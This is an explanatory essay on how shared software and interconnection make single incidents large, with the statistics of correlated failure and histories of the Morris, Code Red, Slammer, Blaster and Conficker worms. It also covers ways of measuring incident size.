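# How single software incidents grew in scale through monoculture and interconnection

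## Monoculture, interconnection and the size of the worst incident

A single software incident is all the harm that follows from one fault, one malicious program or one intrusion campaign, however many organisations it reaches. Most incidents, such as a server crash or the theft of one company's customer list, stay inside one organisation. A few reach many organisations within days or hours. Examples include the Morris worm, a program that copied itself between machines on the early internet in 1988, and the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent to its customers' Windows computers in July 2024. Researchers in computer security, insurance and industrial accidents have explained such cases mainly by two facts: many organisations run the same software, and organisations depend on one another through networks and suppliers.

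The frequency of software incidents and the size of the largest one need not rise together. More incidents alone tend to produce a larger maximum, just as more throws of a handful of dice tend to produce a higher best score. But the largest incident can also grow while incidents become no more frequent, or even rarer, if each failure reaches further than it used to.

### The same flaw, or a path between victims

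In a monoculture many users run the same software, so a flaw in one copy exists in all of them. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reported on a workshop that he and Ken Birman held for the US Air Force, which planned to put nearly identical software on all its desktop computers. They worried that all of those machines would be open to the same attacks. Interconnection refers to links, such as networks, automatic updates, suppliers and shared services, through which a failure in one place reaches others, even if the linked machines have no software in common.

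Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance*, make the same distinction for insurers. They use "systematic" for risk from vulnerabilities that firms share and "systemic" for risk from contagion between connected firms. They model a shared flaw with one random factor, such as the discovery of a way to attack a common program, which raises every firm's failure rate at once. Given that factor, the firms still fail independently. Contagion requires a model of the network itself, like those that epidemiologists use. Other writers use the terms more loosely. Columbia SIPA (2020), the university's school of public affairs, counts both "common cause" and "cascading" failures as systemic risk.

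The year-2000 problem was a shared flaw whose failures hardly spread. Programs all over the world stored years as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900, so the date alone would trigger the fault everywhere, without anything passing from one system to another. The flaw was a programming habit more than a single product, but the effect was the same. The sociologist Charles Perrow notes in *Accidents, Normal* that many failures did occur, including failures of cash machines and traffic lights, but that they stayed isolated. He credits much of this to repairs made beforehand, and also concludes that the world was less tightly linked than many people had thought.

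Interconnection can spread damage between systems that share no flaw. The intruders who stole data from the American retailer Target in 2013 exploited a security hole at one of its suppliers (Böhme, Laube and Riek, 2019, *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis*). Facebook's six-hour outage in 2021 is a larger example. *Systemic Cyber Risk* (Bateman et al.) traces it to one mistaken command during routine maintenance, which disconnected all the company's data centres after a bug in an auditing system let it through. Small businesses that sold through Facebook could not do so during the outage, even if their own computers were working normally.

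A worm needs a path to the next machine and a flaw there that it can use. The number of machines with the flaw limits how many the worm could infect, and the connections between machines determine how many of those it reaches and how soon. Even a very successful worm may infect only a small fraction of the machines it could. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, puts the victims of the Storm worm at between 1 and 10 million out of more than a billion possible ones, which is at most 1%. He explains that computers with the same operating system are still behind different firewalls and run different antivirus programs, and some have patches that others lack.

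### A thousand organisations

If 1,000 organisations each have a 1% chance of failing in any given year, and they fail independently, an average of 10 fail each year. The standard deviation, which measures how much a typical year differs from the average, is the square root of 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 3.1. Most years therefore have between 4 and 16 failures. A year with 30 or more would occur about once in five million years.

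If all 1,000 organisations instead rely on one component that has a 1% chance of failing each year and takes them all down when it does, each organisation's risk is still 1% and the average is still 10 failures a year. But about 99 years in 100 pass with no failures, and in the remaining one all 1,000 fail together.

When organisations fail independently, there are about ten incidents a year, each with one victim, whereas the shared component causes about one incident a century, with a thousand victims. Incidents become a thousand times rarer and the worst one a thousand times larger, but no organisation could notice the change from its own failure rate. If ten such components serve 100 organisations each, the average is still 10 victims a year, and an incident with 100 victims occurs in roughly one year in ten.

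Partial dependence needs a formula. Let n be the number of organisations, p the yearly chance that any one of them fails, and r the correlation between any two: 0 if they fail independently, 1 if they always fail together. The variance of the yearly number of failures, which is the square of the standard deviation, is then

n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) r]

Each organisation contributes p(1 − p) by itself, plus r p(1 − p) for each of the n − 1 others with which it can fail jointly. With 1,000 organisations, there are 1,000 individual terms and 999,000 joint terms, so the joint terms can dominate the total even when r is very small.

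| Correlation r | Average failures a year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to detect by watching any two organisations, yet it more than triples the standard deviation. It also removes the predictability that large numbers usually bring. Among a million independent organisations, the yearly total would average 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 100, so an insurer could predict it to within a few per cent. With r at 0.01, the standard deviation is about 9,950, nearly as large as the average.

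The formula gives the spread of the yearly totals but not the shape of their distribution. An r of 0.01 could mean that the organisations normally fail independently but that all 1,000 fail together about once in ten thousand years. It could also mean that some years are worse than others for everyone, perhaps because attackers have a good new tool. Statisticians often model this second pattern with the beta-binomial distribution, for which R Documentation's *betabin* page gives the same variance formula. Under that model, a year with 50 or more failures comes about once a century, and a year with 1,000 practically never. Estimating the worst case therefore requires knowing which pattern applies, and r can be the same for both.

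Böhme and colleagues work through a similar case from the insurer's side. They take 200 firms, each with a 20% chance of losing $1 million, so the expected total loss is $40 million whatever the correlation. When they set the correlation at 0.3, the insurer runs a real risk of losing $100 million in one period. In practice, r is hard to estimate because insurers have little reliable loss data. In earlier work, Böhme and Gaurav Kataria found that attacks on 35 decoy computers around the world tended to rise and fall together, but they measured attacks, not losses. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, a summary of that work, a malicious insider can cause many linked failures within one firm and few outside it. Such an attack adds little to r as defined here.

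### What standardisation buys

Running the same software as everyone else can still be reasonable. Uniform machines cost less to administer and patch, as Schneider and Birman acknowledge, and staff who move between departments need less retraining. Participants in their workshop also saw a security benefit. They believed, though they had no data to confirm it, that most weaknesses came from badly configured machines. Experts can lock down one configuration carefully and copy it everywhere, whereas a fleet of individually configured machines will almost certainly contain mistakes. The workshop therefore advised the Air Force to go ahead with its uniform desktops, but to add automatic variation between copies of the programs to defend against attacks on the software itself. Schneier, who had co-written a well-known warning against monoculture in 2003, came to a similar view, that one operating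 system run by experts is safer than two run by people with less expertise.

In the example, standardisation can lower p while raising r. Suppose good maintenance halves the shared component's chance of failure, to 0.5% a year. The average falls from 10 failures a year to 5, and every organisation is safer than it was on its own, but all 1,000 still fail together about once in 200 years. When that happens, no competitor can step in and everyone needs the same repair engineers. Much of this extra harm falls on an organisation's customers and on insurers, so an organisation choosing software for itself has every reason to accept the risk. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group, argues similarly in The New Republic's *Why the Tech Industry Refuses to Learn From Disastrous Outages* that the benefits of scale push firms towards a small set of vendors, and that single companies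 will struggle to resist.

### Tight coupling

How far a failure spreads also depends on whether anyone has time to stop it. Perrow developed his theory of accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. One of its two main concepts is tight coupling, in which a failure in one part of a system reaches the next too fast for anyone to intervene. Operators cannot delay or reorder steps, there is little slack, and the only substitutes are those the designers provided. For example, nobody can isolate a failed component of a dam, so others fail too. A university is loosely coupled, since a colleague can take an absent teacher's class and a dean can retract a bad decision before it does much harm.

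Perrow's other concept is interactive complexity, the tendency of small failures to combine in ways that nobody foresaw. He held that serious accidents are rare but inevitable in a complex system that is also tightly coupled. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) find this too pessimistic in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, and was right that backups add complexity, but engineers can also loosen the coupling. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft far enough apart that there is time to correct a mistake. Loosening the coupling usually sacrifices some efficiency or functionality, which is why designers choose tight coupling.

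Whenever software vendors send out an update, they choose whether to release it in stages or to everyone at once. Suppose 1,000 organisations run a product and its next update is faulty. If the vendor sends the update to ten customers and waits a day, the incident probably ends with ten victims. If it sends the same update to everyone within the hour, there are a thousand victims before the first complaint reaches someone who can act on it.

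Perrow (2011), in *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, applied his theory to operating systems and had to explain why Microsoft's roughly 90% share had not already led to much worse trouble. He argued that the operating system is only one layer, and that beneath the common standards, computers run in millions of different configurations, on separate networks with separate defences, so they are less tightly coupled than the market share would suggest. His argument describes the systems of 2011, and a vendor that can change millions of machines at once removes some of the loose coupling he relied on.

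### Heavy tails

A distribution of incident sizes has a heavy tail when the chance of an incident falls slowly as size increases, so that the rare, largest incidents are many times larger than typical ones. Losses from computer incidents have a heavy tail, unlike human height, where the tallest person on record was less than twice as tall as an average adult. Böhme and colleagues cite a study by Biener, Eling and Wirfs of 994 publicly reported losses between 1971 and 2009, with a median of $1.9 million, a mean of $40.5 million and a maximum of $13.3 billion. The largest loss was about 7,000 times the median and made up a third of all the money lost.

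With data like these, the average cost over a few quiet years is a poor predictor of the cost of the next bad year. Statisticians describe the far end of the distribution with a tail index, an exponent they estimate from past incidents. If the index is 1, an incident at least twice as large is half as likely; if it is 2, a quarter as likely. A lower index means a heavier tail. The index also determines how much the largest incident grows as the number of incidents increases. With an index of 1, twice as many incidents will typically make the largest about twice as large, while with an index of 2, the same growth takes four times as many incidents.

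Shared software can give incident sizes a heavy tail even if the quality of the code stays the same. If a few components serve many organisations and most serve only a handful, equally likely faults will cause incidents of very different sizes. The tail of actual incidents may not be as heavy as this suggests. Biener, Eling and Wirfs found that computer-related losses had shorter tails than the other operational losses in their database. Böhme and colleagues observe that very heavy tails appear mainly in counts of stolen records, while financial losses have more moderate tails. They suggest that the cost of a breach may rise more slowly than the number of records stolen.

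## Self-spreading worms, from Morris in 1988 to Conficker in 2008

Worms, which copy themselves without a person's help, caused many of the early incidents that reached large numbers of organisations within hours. Researchers have measured the speed and size of several outbreaks, and the fastest worms did not cause the largest ones.

### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the internet, then a network of about 60,000 computers that served mainly researchers. By the next morning, the worm had slowed the machines at Purdue University so badly that Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist there, could not read the email warning him about it. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) describes step by step how the worm worked.

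The Morris worm exploited flaws in two standard programs. Sendmail, which delivered mail on most machines running the Unix operating system, had a debugging mode that let a sender address a message to a set of commands instead of a person, and the receiving machine would run them. Many vendors and administrators left this mode on. The finger program, which answered requests for information about a machine's users, read each request into a 512-byte space without checking the request's length. The worm sent 536 bytes, and the extra bytes overwrote the record of where the program should continue, so it ran instructions hidden in the request. Programmers call this a buffer overflow, and Code Red and Slammer later exploited the same type of flaw.

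The worm could also get in by guessing passwords. Unix kept its users' encrypted passwords in a file that anyone could read, so the worm encrypted its guesses and compared the results with the file. It tried the account name, the same name doubled or reversed, and the user's own names, then a built-in list of 432 words, then the machine's online dictionary. At some sites this revealed more than half the passwords. Many machines also kept lists of other machines whose users could log in without a password, and the worm followed these lists from one machine to the next. Here the software was working as its designers intended, so the worm spread through interconnection alone.

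Once in, the worm sent 99 lines of source code, which the target machine compiled and ran. This small program connected back to the machine it had come from and fetched two compiled versions of the main worm, one for Sun 3 workstations and one for VAX minicomputers, both running Berkeley Unix (BSD). It tried each in turn, and neither would run on any other type of computer. The finger attack worked only on the VAX and crashed the finger program on a Sun, although Spafford estimates that a Sun version would have taken a few hours to write. The number of machines the worm could infect therefore depended on how much work Morris had done as well as on what software people ran.

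Morris had included a check to keep copies of the worm from accumulating on a machine. Each new copy looked for another on the same machine, and a random draw decided which of the two would quit. But the losing copy did a good deal of password guessing before it quit, and one copy in seven skipped the check and ran indefinitely. Spafford considers these "immortal" copies the likely main cause of the overload. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), written by members of an MIT team that analyzed the worm, puts more weight on timing errors. When several copies arrived within a few seconds of each other, or the machine was slow, the check failed and the copies kept running. Each extra copy slowed the machine further and made the next failure more likely. At the University of Utah, the average number of programs waiting for a machine's processor, normally below 10 at night,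 reached about 100. The overload caused most of the harm, but it also exposed the worm within hours.

Programmers at Berkeley mailed out a first repair for sendmail before six the next morning. The worm soon reinfected repaired machines through finger, and Berkeley posted repairs for both flaws that evening. Many sites had meanwhile cut themselves off from the network, which blocked both the worm and the instructions for removing it. A friend of Morris's had posted an anonymous warning with correct advice at 3:34 a.m., but it took more than a day to get through. Metzger (1998), in a message to the security mailing list Bugtraq, recalled that deleting the worm from a single machine at the research company Bellcore was easy, but the machine caught it again at once unless the staff had first split up the network and cleaned every machine in each part. Bellcore was mostly back in operation the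 same evening, and most other sites were free of the worm by Friday evening, two days after its release.

Common software also helped the defenders, because one repair worked at every affected site and many people knew the code. Spafford therefore opposed switching to a mix of incompatible systems in response to the worm. He thought the switch would reduce the pool of experts without stopping a determined attacker.

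### Where the figure of 6,000 comes from

Writers often say that the Morris worm infected 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet. The figure of 60,000 machines on the internet comes from a talk that Mark Lottor gave in October 1988 to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the network's technical standards. The tenth comes from a television interview on the evening after the release, when two MIT staff members told a visiting Boston camera crew that the worm had infected an estimated 10% of the institute's 2,000 hosts. Eichin and Rochlis write that this rate was "a pure guess", though it seemed reasonable at the time. Some reporters explained how they had applied it to the whole internet, while others wrote only that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

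Nobody officially counted the machines the Morris worm infected, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network estimated 1,000 to 3,000. Spafford first put the figure at less than 5% of machines, which would be fewer than 3,000, but his *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003) gives 3,000 to 6,000.

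Infection rates varied too much between sites for any one to represent the rest. At the University of Pennsylvania, the worm made 210 attempts in 12 hours and infected nothing, while at the research institute SRI it infected between a third and a half of some 120 machines. According to a report from Stanford, the worm infected most of the campus's roughly 2,500 Unix machines. If that was right, Stanford alone had more infections than the lowest estimate for the whole internet. The evidence supports a total of about 1,000 to 6,000 infected machines, or 2% to 10% of the network.

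### Code Red

The internet grew more than a thousandfold over the next 12 years, yet the worms of that period did not spread widely. Some email viruses, such as ILOVEYOU in 2000, reached very large numbers of people, but they needed someone to open an attachment.

On 18 June 2001 the security company eEye announced a buffer overflow in IIS, Microsoft's web server, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The Code Red worm began exploiting the flaw on 12 July. It defaced some websites and was programmed to flood the White House's website with traffic from the 20th of each month. To find victims, each copy probed a random series of internet addresses.

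The first version of Code Red had a mistake in how it generated random addresses to probe. A computer generates random numbers from a starting value called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same series. Every copy of the worm used the same seeds, so every copy probed the same addresses in the same order. New copies mostly probed machines that earlier ones had already infected or failed to infect, so the worm spread slowly. On 19 July a version appeared whose seed varied from copy to copy. It was otherwise almost identical, and the flaw it exploited, the network and the number of unpatched servers had hardly changed in that week. The new version infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours.

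Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red*, obtained this count by watching a block containing 1/256 of all internet addresses. Few computers used the block, so a machine that sent web requests to nonexistent addresses there was probably searching at random. The researchers counted a machine as infected after at least two such requests. They regard the result as a lower bound because they saw only a sample of the worm's probes and the worm was programmed to stop spreading at midnight. Over periods longer than a day, address counts can instead be too high, because many home computers get a new address each time they connect. Most of the victims were home and small-business users. CAIDA (2001), the San Diego measurement group where the three worked, found that 43% of the infected machines were in the United States and 11% in Korea.

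Code Red also harmed devices it could not infect. Some routers, modems and printers with built-in web pages crashed or restarted when they received its unusual request. The worm infected about 60 times as many machines as the highest estimate for the Morris worm. But the internet had grown to more than 100 million hosts by then, so the share infected was far smaller, well under 1%.

Two more worms followed within two months. Code Red II, an unrelated program that used the same flaw, sent an eighth of its probes to completely random addresses and the rest to addresses similar to the infected machine's. Moore and colleagues explain that machines on the same network are more likely to run the same software, so the worm exploited local monocultures. Once past an organisation's firewall, which filters traffic from outside, it could spread quickly among the machines inside. Nimda, in September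 2001, spread by about five methods, including email, shared folders and the back doors that Code Red II had left. At the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, probes from Nimda rose from almost none to nearly 100 a second in half an hour.

### How a scanning worm grows

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, showed that the growth of Code Red closely followed the logistic equation, which epidemiologists use for infections in a closed population:

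da/dt = K a (1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, t is time, and da/dt is the speed at which that share grows. K is the number of machines that one infected machine infects per hour at the start, when nearly all the others are still clean. The factor a appears because every infected machine scans for others, so twice as many infected machines find vulnerable ones twice as fast. The factor 1 − a is the chance that a vulnerable machine is still clean when a probe reaches it, so once half the vulnerable machines are infected, half the probes that reach one are wasted.

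The solution is

a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

where T is the moment at which half the vulnerable machines are infected. Well before T, the infection doubles every 0.69/K hours. After T, growth slows as the worm runs out of clean machines.

K depends on how many addresses each copy probes and how many of those belong to vulnerable machines. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so with 359,000 vulnerable machines, about one probe in 12,000 would reach one. According to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides on a later worm, a copy of Code Red sent about 6 probes a second, or 21,600 an hour. Dividing by 12,000 gives a K of 1.8 per hour, the same value Staniford and colleagues obtained by fitting the curve to one site's record of incoming probes.

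With that K, a worm starting from one machine would infect half of the 359,000 in about seven hours and 90% in a little over eight. At the halfway point it would be infecting about 2,700 machines a minute. The corrected Code Red appeared at about 10:00 universal time, and six and a half hours later Moore and colleagues measured more than 2,000 new infections a minute. Other measurements imply different values of K. The same researchers observed about 11 probes a second, which would make K 3.3, and later reports gave a doubling time of 37 minutes, which would make it 1.1.

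Monoculture gives a worm more possible victims and makes it spread faster. If a flawed program becomes twice as common, the number of possible victims doubles, and so does the worm's initial infection rate, K, because each probe is twice as likely to hit a vulnerable machine. Patching reduces both. When Code Red became active again on 1 August, Staniford and colleagues found a K of only 0.7 and inferred that fewer than 40% of the original machines were still vulnerable. Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses that day, 77% of the July total, so patching may have had less effect than that estimate suggests.

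The equation unrealistically assumes that nobody patches or disconnects a machine during the outbreak, that no firewall blocks the worm and that all targets are equally easy to find. Worms that scan nearby addresses more often, such as Code Red II, do not fit it well.

### Forecasts of faster worms

Staniford and colleagues used their analysis to work out how an attacker could make a worm spread faster. A random search is slowest at the beginning, when few copies are searching. By the equation, Code Red would have needed about five of its eight hours to reach its first 10,000 machines. An attacker could skip most of this stage by preparing a "hit list" of 10,000 to 50,000 promising targets. Each copy would give half of its remaining list to the next machine it infected, so the worm would get through the whole list in seconds. After that, the copies could divide the internet's addresses instead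 of repeatedly probing the same ones.

The researchers named this combination a Warhol worm, after the fifteen minutes of fame attributed to Andy Warhol. Science News described a simulation by Nicholas Weaver in which such a worm, with a hit list of 10,000 machines and 100 probes a second, reached a million computers in as little as eight minutes. If the attacker already had a list of nearly all vulnerable machines, Staniford and colleagues expected the worm to need only tens of seconds. They also described a slow worm that would hide in ordinary traffic between computers, without scanning, and could take over more than 10 million machines before anyone noticed. They proposed a public body modelled on the US Centers for Disease Control to detect and analyse outbreaks.

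eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* asked whether a worm could again infect 10% of the internet. Some experts doubted it, saying that the machines online had become too varied.

### Slammer

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 universal time on Saturday 25 January 2003, less than six months after the forecasts. It exploited a buffer overflow in Microsoft's SQL Server database and in a smaller version that came with other products. Microsoft had released a patch the previous summer. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

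Slammer spread so fast because it did not wait for replies. A copy of Code Red had to contact a machine and receive an answer before it could send itself, so it lost much of its time on addresses that never answered. Slammer was 376 bytes long and fit in a single 404-byte packet, as IT World Canada's *Slammer was fastest spreading worm yet* explains. The database it attacked accepted such packets without any earlier exchange, so a single packet was enough to infect a vulnerable machine. A copy could send packets as fast as its connection allowed, which the Slammer slides put at 280 a second on a 1 Mbps line and 28,000 a second on a 100 Mbps line.

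In the logistic equation, a doubling time of 8.5 seconds corresponds to a growth rate, K, of 294 per hour. With an estimated 75,000 victims, that implies each copy sent an average of about 4,700 probes a second, which is between the two speeds on the slides.

| | Code Red, July 2001 | Slammer, January 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines infected | 359,000 | 75,000 |
| Probes per second from each copy | 6 | 4,700 |
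| K, per hour | 1.8 | 294 |
| Doubling time implied by K | 23 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Time from one machine to 90%, by the equation | 8.3 hours | 2.7 minutes |

The real outbreak followed the equation for about 40 seconds. After roughly three minutes the copies were sending 55 million probes a second, and parts of the internet had no capacity left. The congestion slowed the worm but also caused most of the damage. Many sites lost their connections, some cash machines stopped working and airlines cancelled flights. Slammer did not delete or steal anything, but Weaver pointed out in a statement published by the San Diego Supercomputer Center that a slightly larger version could have erased the infected machines' hard drives.

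Bradner (2003), in *Doing better than Andy*, concluded that even the forecasters had underestimated how fast a worm could spread. Slammer used ordinary random search with very small packets and didn't need a hit list. But it infected only about a fifth as many machines as Code Red, far fewer than a million. Moore and colleagues found that errors in the worm's random numbers did not slow it down but made infections harder to count, so the total is uncertain.

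K determines how soon a worm reaches the vulnerable machines, while the number of those machines determines the size of the outbreak. Administrators had most of a night and a day to fight the Morris worm, and even Code Red left some hours for patching. Slammer's outbreak was nearly over before anyone could have analysed the worm, an example of what Perrow calls tight coupling. Greater variety of software would have reduced the number of victims without necessarily giving defenders enough time. If only 7,500 machines had been vulnerable, K would have been ten times lower, but the worm would still have infected 90% of them in about 23 minutes.

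The Witty worm of March 2004 attacked the security products of one company, Internet Security Systems, a day after a flaw in them was announced. It infected about 12,000 machines within half an hour and, unlike Slammer, destroyed data on their disks. Because the products were less common, the worm had fewer machines to infect, but the people using them were no safer.

### Blaster and Conficker

Code Red and Slammer attacked server software, which most personal computers did not run. Blaster, which appeared on 11 August 2003, exploited a flaw in a service that Windows 2000 and Windows XP started automatically, so ordinary home and office computers were vulnerable. Microsoft had issued a patch less than four weeks earlier, but many people had not installed it. Infected computers often restarted repeatedly, which could keep them from finishing downloading the patch.

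Researchers who monitored network traffic counted hundreds of thousands of machines infected by Blaster. Microsoft, which could recognise infected machines when they contacted its update service, later put the number at 8 million or more. Part of the gap probably arose because some machines shared an internet address or sat behind a firewall, so outside observers could not tell them apart. Counts of Code Red may have missed machines for the same reason, so how the two worms compare depends heavily on the counting method.

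Conficker appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft issued an emergency patch for the flaw it exploited in Windows file and printer sharing. A second version also copied itself to USB sticks and guessed passwords on shared folders, much as the Morris worm had guessed passwords twenty years before. These methods let it spread inside organisations whose firewalls blocked it from outside, and it reached hospitals and the networks of the British and French armed forces. Estimates of the number of infected machines ranged from a few million to more than ten million.

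Conficker did little damage for a worm of its size. Every day the infected machines calculated 250 web addresses from the date and tried to contact them for new instructions. Security companies and researchers worked out the addresses in advance and registered them first. A later version could choose from 50,000 addresses a day, and in April 2009 Conficker's controllers used it to install a spam program and fake antivirus software on some machines. They never launched the large attack that many people feared. Conficker infected perhaps a hundred times as many machines as Slammer, but Slammer interrupted more services on its first day.

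The 2002 forecasts described worms that would infect millions of computers extremely quickly. No worm of this period did that. Slammer spread as fast as forecast but did not reach millions of computers, and Blaster and Conficker took days or months to do so.

### Why network worms became rare

Large outbreaks of this type became uncommon after the Sasser worm of May 2004, which resembled Blaster. Conficker was the main exception until worms returned in 2017. A shortage of targets or attackers cannot explain the decline, because the number of computers and malicious programs kept growing.

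Firewalls were one reason. In August 2004 Microsoft released Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, which switched on the built-in firewall by default. The firewall blocked most connections that the computer had not requested, which scanning worms depend on. The Zotob worm of August 2005 mainly hit organisations that still used Windows 2000, which had no comparable protection.

Home routers had a similar effect, largely by accident, since families bought them to connect a second computer. A router uses address translation to let several computers share one public internet address, and it keeps track of which computer requested each incoming reply. A probe from a worm scanning random addresses is not a reply to anything, so the router normally discards it before it reaches a computer.

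The corrected version of Code Red appeared 23 days after the patch for the flaw it exploited, Blaster 26 days after its patch, and Slammer about six months after. Once automatic updates patched home computers within days, worms that arrived this late had far fewer machines to infect.

Together, such defences can stop a worm even if each is incomplete. If an infected machine stays infected for one day before its owner cleans it, the outbreak grows only if the machine infects more than one other in that time. With Code Red's K, it would initially infect about 43. If firewalls, address translation and patching each remove three-quarters of the remaining targets, one in 64 is left, so each machine infects only about 0.7 others and the worm dies out. The same defences would have been too weak against Slammer, since each copy would still have infected about 110 machines in a day. Flaws like Slammer's,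 which a worm can exploit with a single packet in a service that many machines expose to the internet, are much rarer than ordinary ones.

Attackers' motives also changed. Morris had no evident plan to profit from his worm, and whoever wrote Slammer gained nothing from it. By the mid-2000s criminals could earn money by sending spam from other people's computers, stealing bank passwords or renting out infected machines. This worked only while the owners noticed nothing, and a worm that doubled every few minutes would have drawn the attention of security companies, journalists and the police within a day. Conficker attracted this kind of attention, and although its controllers had millions of machines, a large group of experts watched nearly everything they did with them.

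These changes came within a few years of one another, so their separate effects are hard to measure. The technical defences explain why a given worm would have reached fewer machines, and the profit motive explains why attackers wrote fewer fast worms. Large, sudden outbreaks became rarer between 2004 and 2008 even though attacks overall became more frequent and Windows still ran on about nine in ten personal computers.

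## How to measure the size of an incident across decades

Counts of the machines infected by the Blaster worm differed by millions. Comparing incidents from different decades is harder still, because few measures apply to all of them. The number of customer records stolen is a useful measure of a recent data breach, but the internet of 1988 didn't have 100 million customer records to steal. Researchers can estimate a worm's spread by counting its probes, but a faulty update that crashes computers without spreading produces none.

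### Machines and organisations

The number of machines hit is the oldest measure and suits worms best. Rough estimates exist from 1988, but good counts begin in 2001 with Code Red. A machine count measures how far a program spread but not what it did there, so it ranks Conficker far above Slammer. The number of people using each machine has also changed. GAO quotes an October 1988 estimate of over half a million internet users, or about eight per machine, so losing one machine could stop several people's work. Many people now use several machines each.

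Measuring an incident by the share of vulnerable machines it infected corrects for the growth of the internet, but it requires a count of those machines. No such count exists for the Morris worm. A Berkeley researcher told GAO that about three-quarters of the machines on the internet, or about 45,000, ran some version of Unix. By that estimate, the worm infected between 2% and 13% of Unix machines, and a larger, unknown share of the Suns and VAXes on which it could run. Usable figures begin in the 2000s, and one of the first is for Slammer, which infected 90% of vulnerable machines. A high share can still mean a small incident. Witty infected nearly every vulnerable machine, but there were only about 12,000 of them.

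Counting organisations works for worms, outages and thefts, and is the most relevant measure for shared software and suppliers. But it gives a hospital group the same weight as a dental practice, and it needs a threshold for how much an organisation must lose before it counts. In 1988 the internet linked over 500 networks, and nobody recorded how many the Morris worm had entered. Lists of breached organisations became common in the 2000s, after American states began to require companies to disclose data thefts, but there was no agreed threshold for harm until the 2020s.

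### Records exposed

Those disclosure laws also produced the best long series on any type of incident, a count of the personal records that outsiders took or could have taken. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) covers 1,713 American breaches of more than 10,000 records each, from January 2005 to September 2017. Together they exposed about 14 billion records, 3 billion of them in the largest breach.

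Wheatley and colleagues also show that the cost of a breach grows much more slowly than the number of records. They cite an average of $148 per record for breaches of up to 100,000 records, but $1 to $5 for those above 50 million. By those figures, a breach of 100,000 records costs about $15 million and one of 50 million costs $50 million to $250 million, so 500 times as many records cost roughly 3 to 17 times as much. One of the studies they review found that cost grows as the number of records raised to the power 0.3, so ten times as many records would only double the cost.

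Record counts also miss every incident in which nobody took data. In 2021 a criminal group disrupted the Irish health service for months. Ciaran Martin, founder of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out in Computer Weekly's *Cyber Monitoring Centre develops hurricane scale to count cost of cyber attacks* that the service had to notify regulators only once the group published some patients' data. A list of breaches would include the incident because of that publication, which was the least harmful part of the attack.

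### Hours of lost service

The length of an outage is easy to understand and often easy to establish, but it does not show how many people needed the service or what they needed it for. By length alone, six hours without Facebook is as large an incident as six hours without a hospital's blood tests. Electricity companies partly correct for this by multiplying the hours by the number of customers cut off, but software suppliers rarely publish that number. The length also depends on whether it is measured for the supplier or for its customers. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update in 2024 in under an hour and a half, but some customers needed days to repair their computers.

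Long outages of widely used services can cost fairly little. The risk modelling company CyberCube expected a Microsoft 365 outage that stretched over three days in November to cause less than $100 million in insured losses worldwide, with an upper bound of $350 million, according to Actuarial Post's *Less than $100m estimated losses from Microsoft outage*. Few comparable outage records exist from before the 2010s, when many companies moved their work to a few cloud providers.

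### What the Morris worm cost

Money is the only measure that can, in principle, cover every type of incident in every decade. Old losses are easy to adjust for inflation because price indexes go back much further than computer networks. The losses themselves are hard to estimate, and figures for the Morris worm differ by a factor of nearly a thousand.

The highest damage estimate, $96 million, came from John McAfee, who sold antivirus software and spoke for a trade group called the Computer Virus Industry Association. Virus Bulletin (1990), a trade journal, reported that a commission of inquiry at Cornell dismissed his report as "grossly exaggerated and self-serving" and that most knowledgeable observers accepted Eugene Spafford's figure of $200,000. GAO cited a range of $100,000 to $10 million from the Harvard researcher who had also estimated the number of infected machines, but made no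 estimate of its own.

US consumer prices are roughly 2.8 times what they were in 1988. The table shows each estimate in today's prices, divided by the highest and lowest plausible numbers of infected machines.

| Estimate | Total in 1988 | Total in today's prices | Per machine today, if 6,000 infected | Per machine today, if 1,000 infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard researcher, low | $100,000 | $280,000 | $47 | $280 |
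| Spafford | $200,000 | $560,000 | $93 | $560 |
| Harvard researcher, high | $10 million | $28 million | $4,700 | $28,000 |
| McAfee | $96 million | $270 million | $45,000 | $270,000 |

NASA's Ames Research Center and Lawrence Livermore gave GAO their own figures of $72,500 and $100,000, mostly for staff time. Their sum of $172,500 exceeds the bottom of the Harvard range and leaves only $27,500 of Spafford's $200,000 total for Berkeley, MIT, Purdue, Stanford and everyone else. Spafford's figure is too low unless the two laboratories counted costs far more generously than he did.

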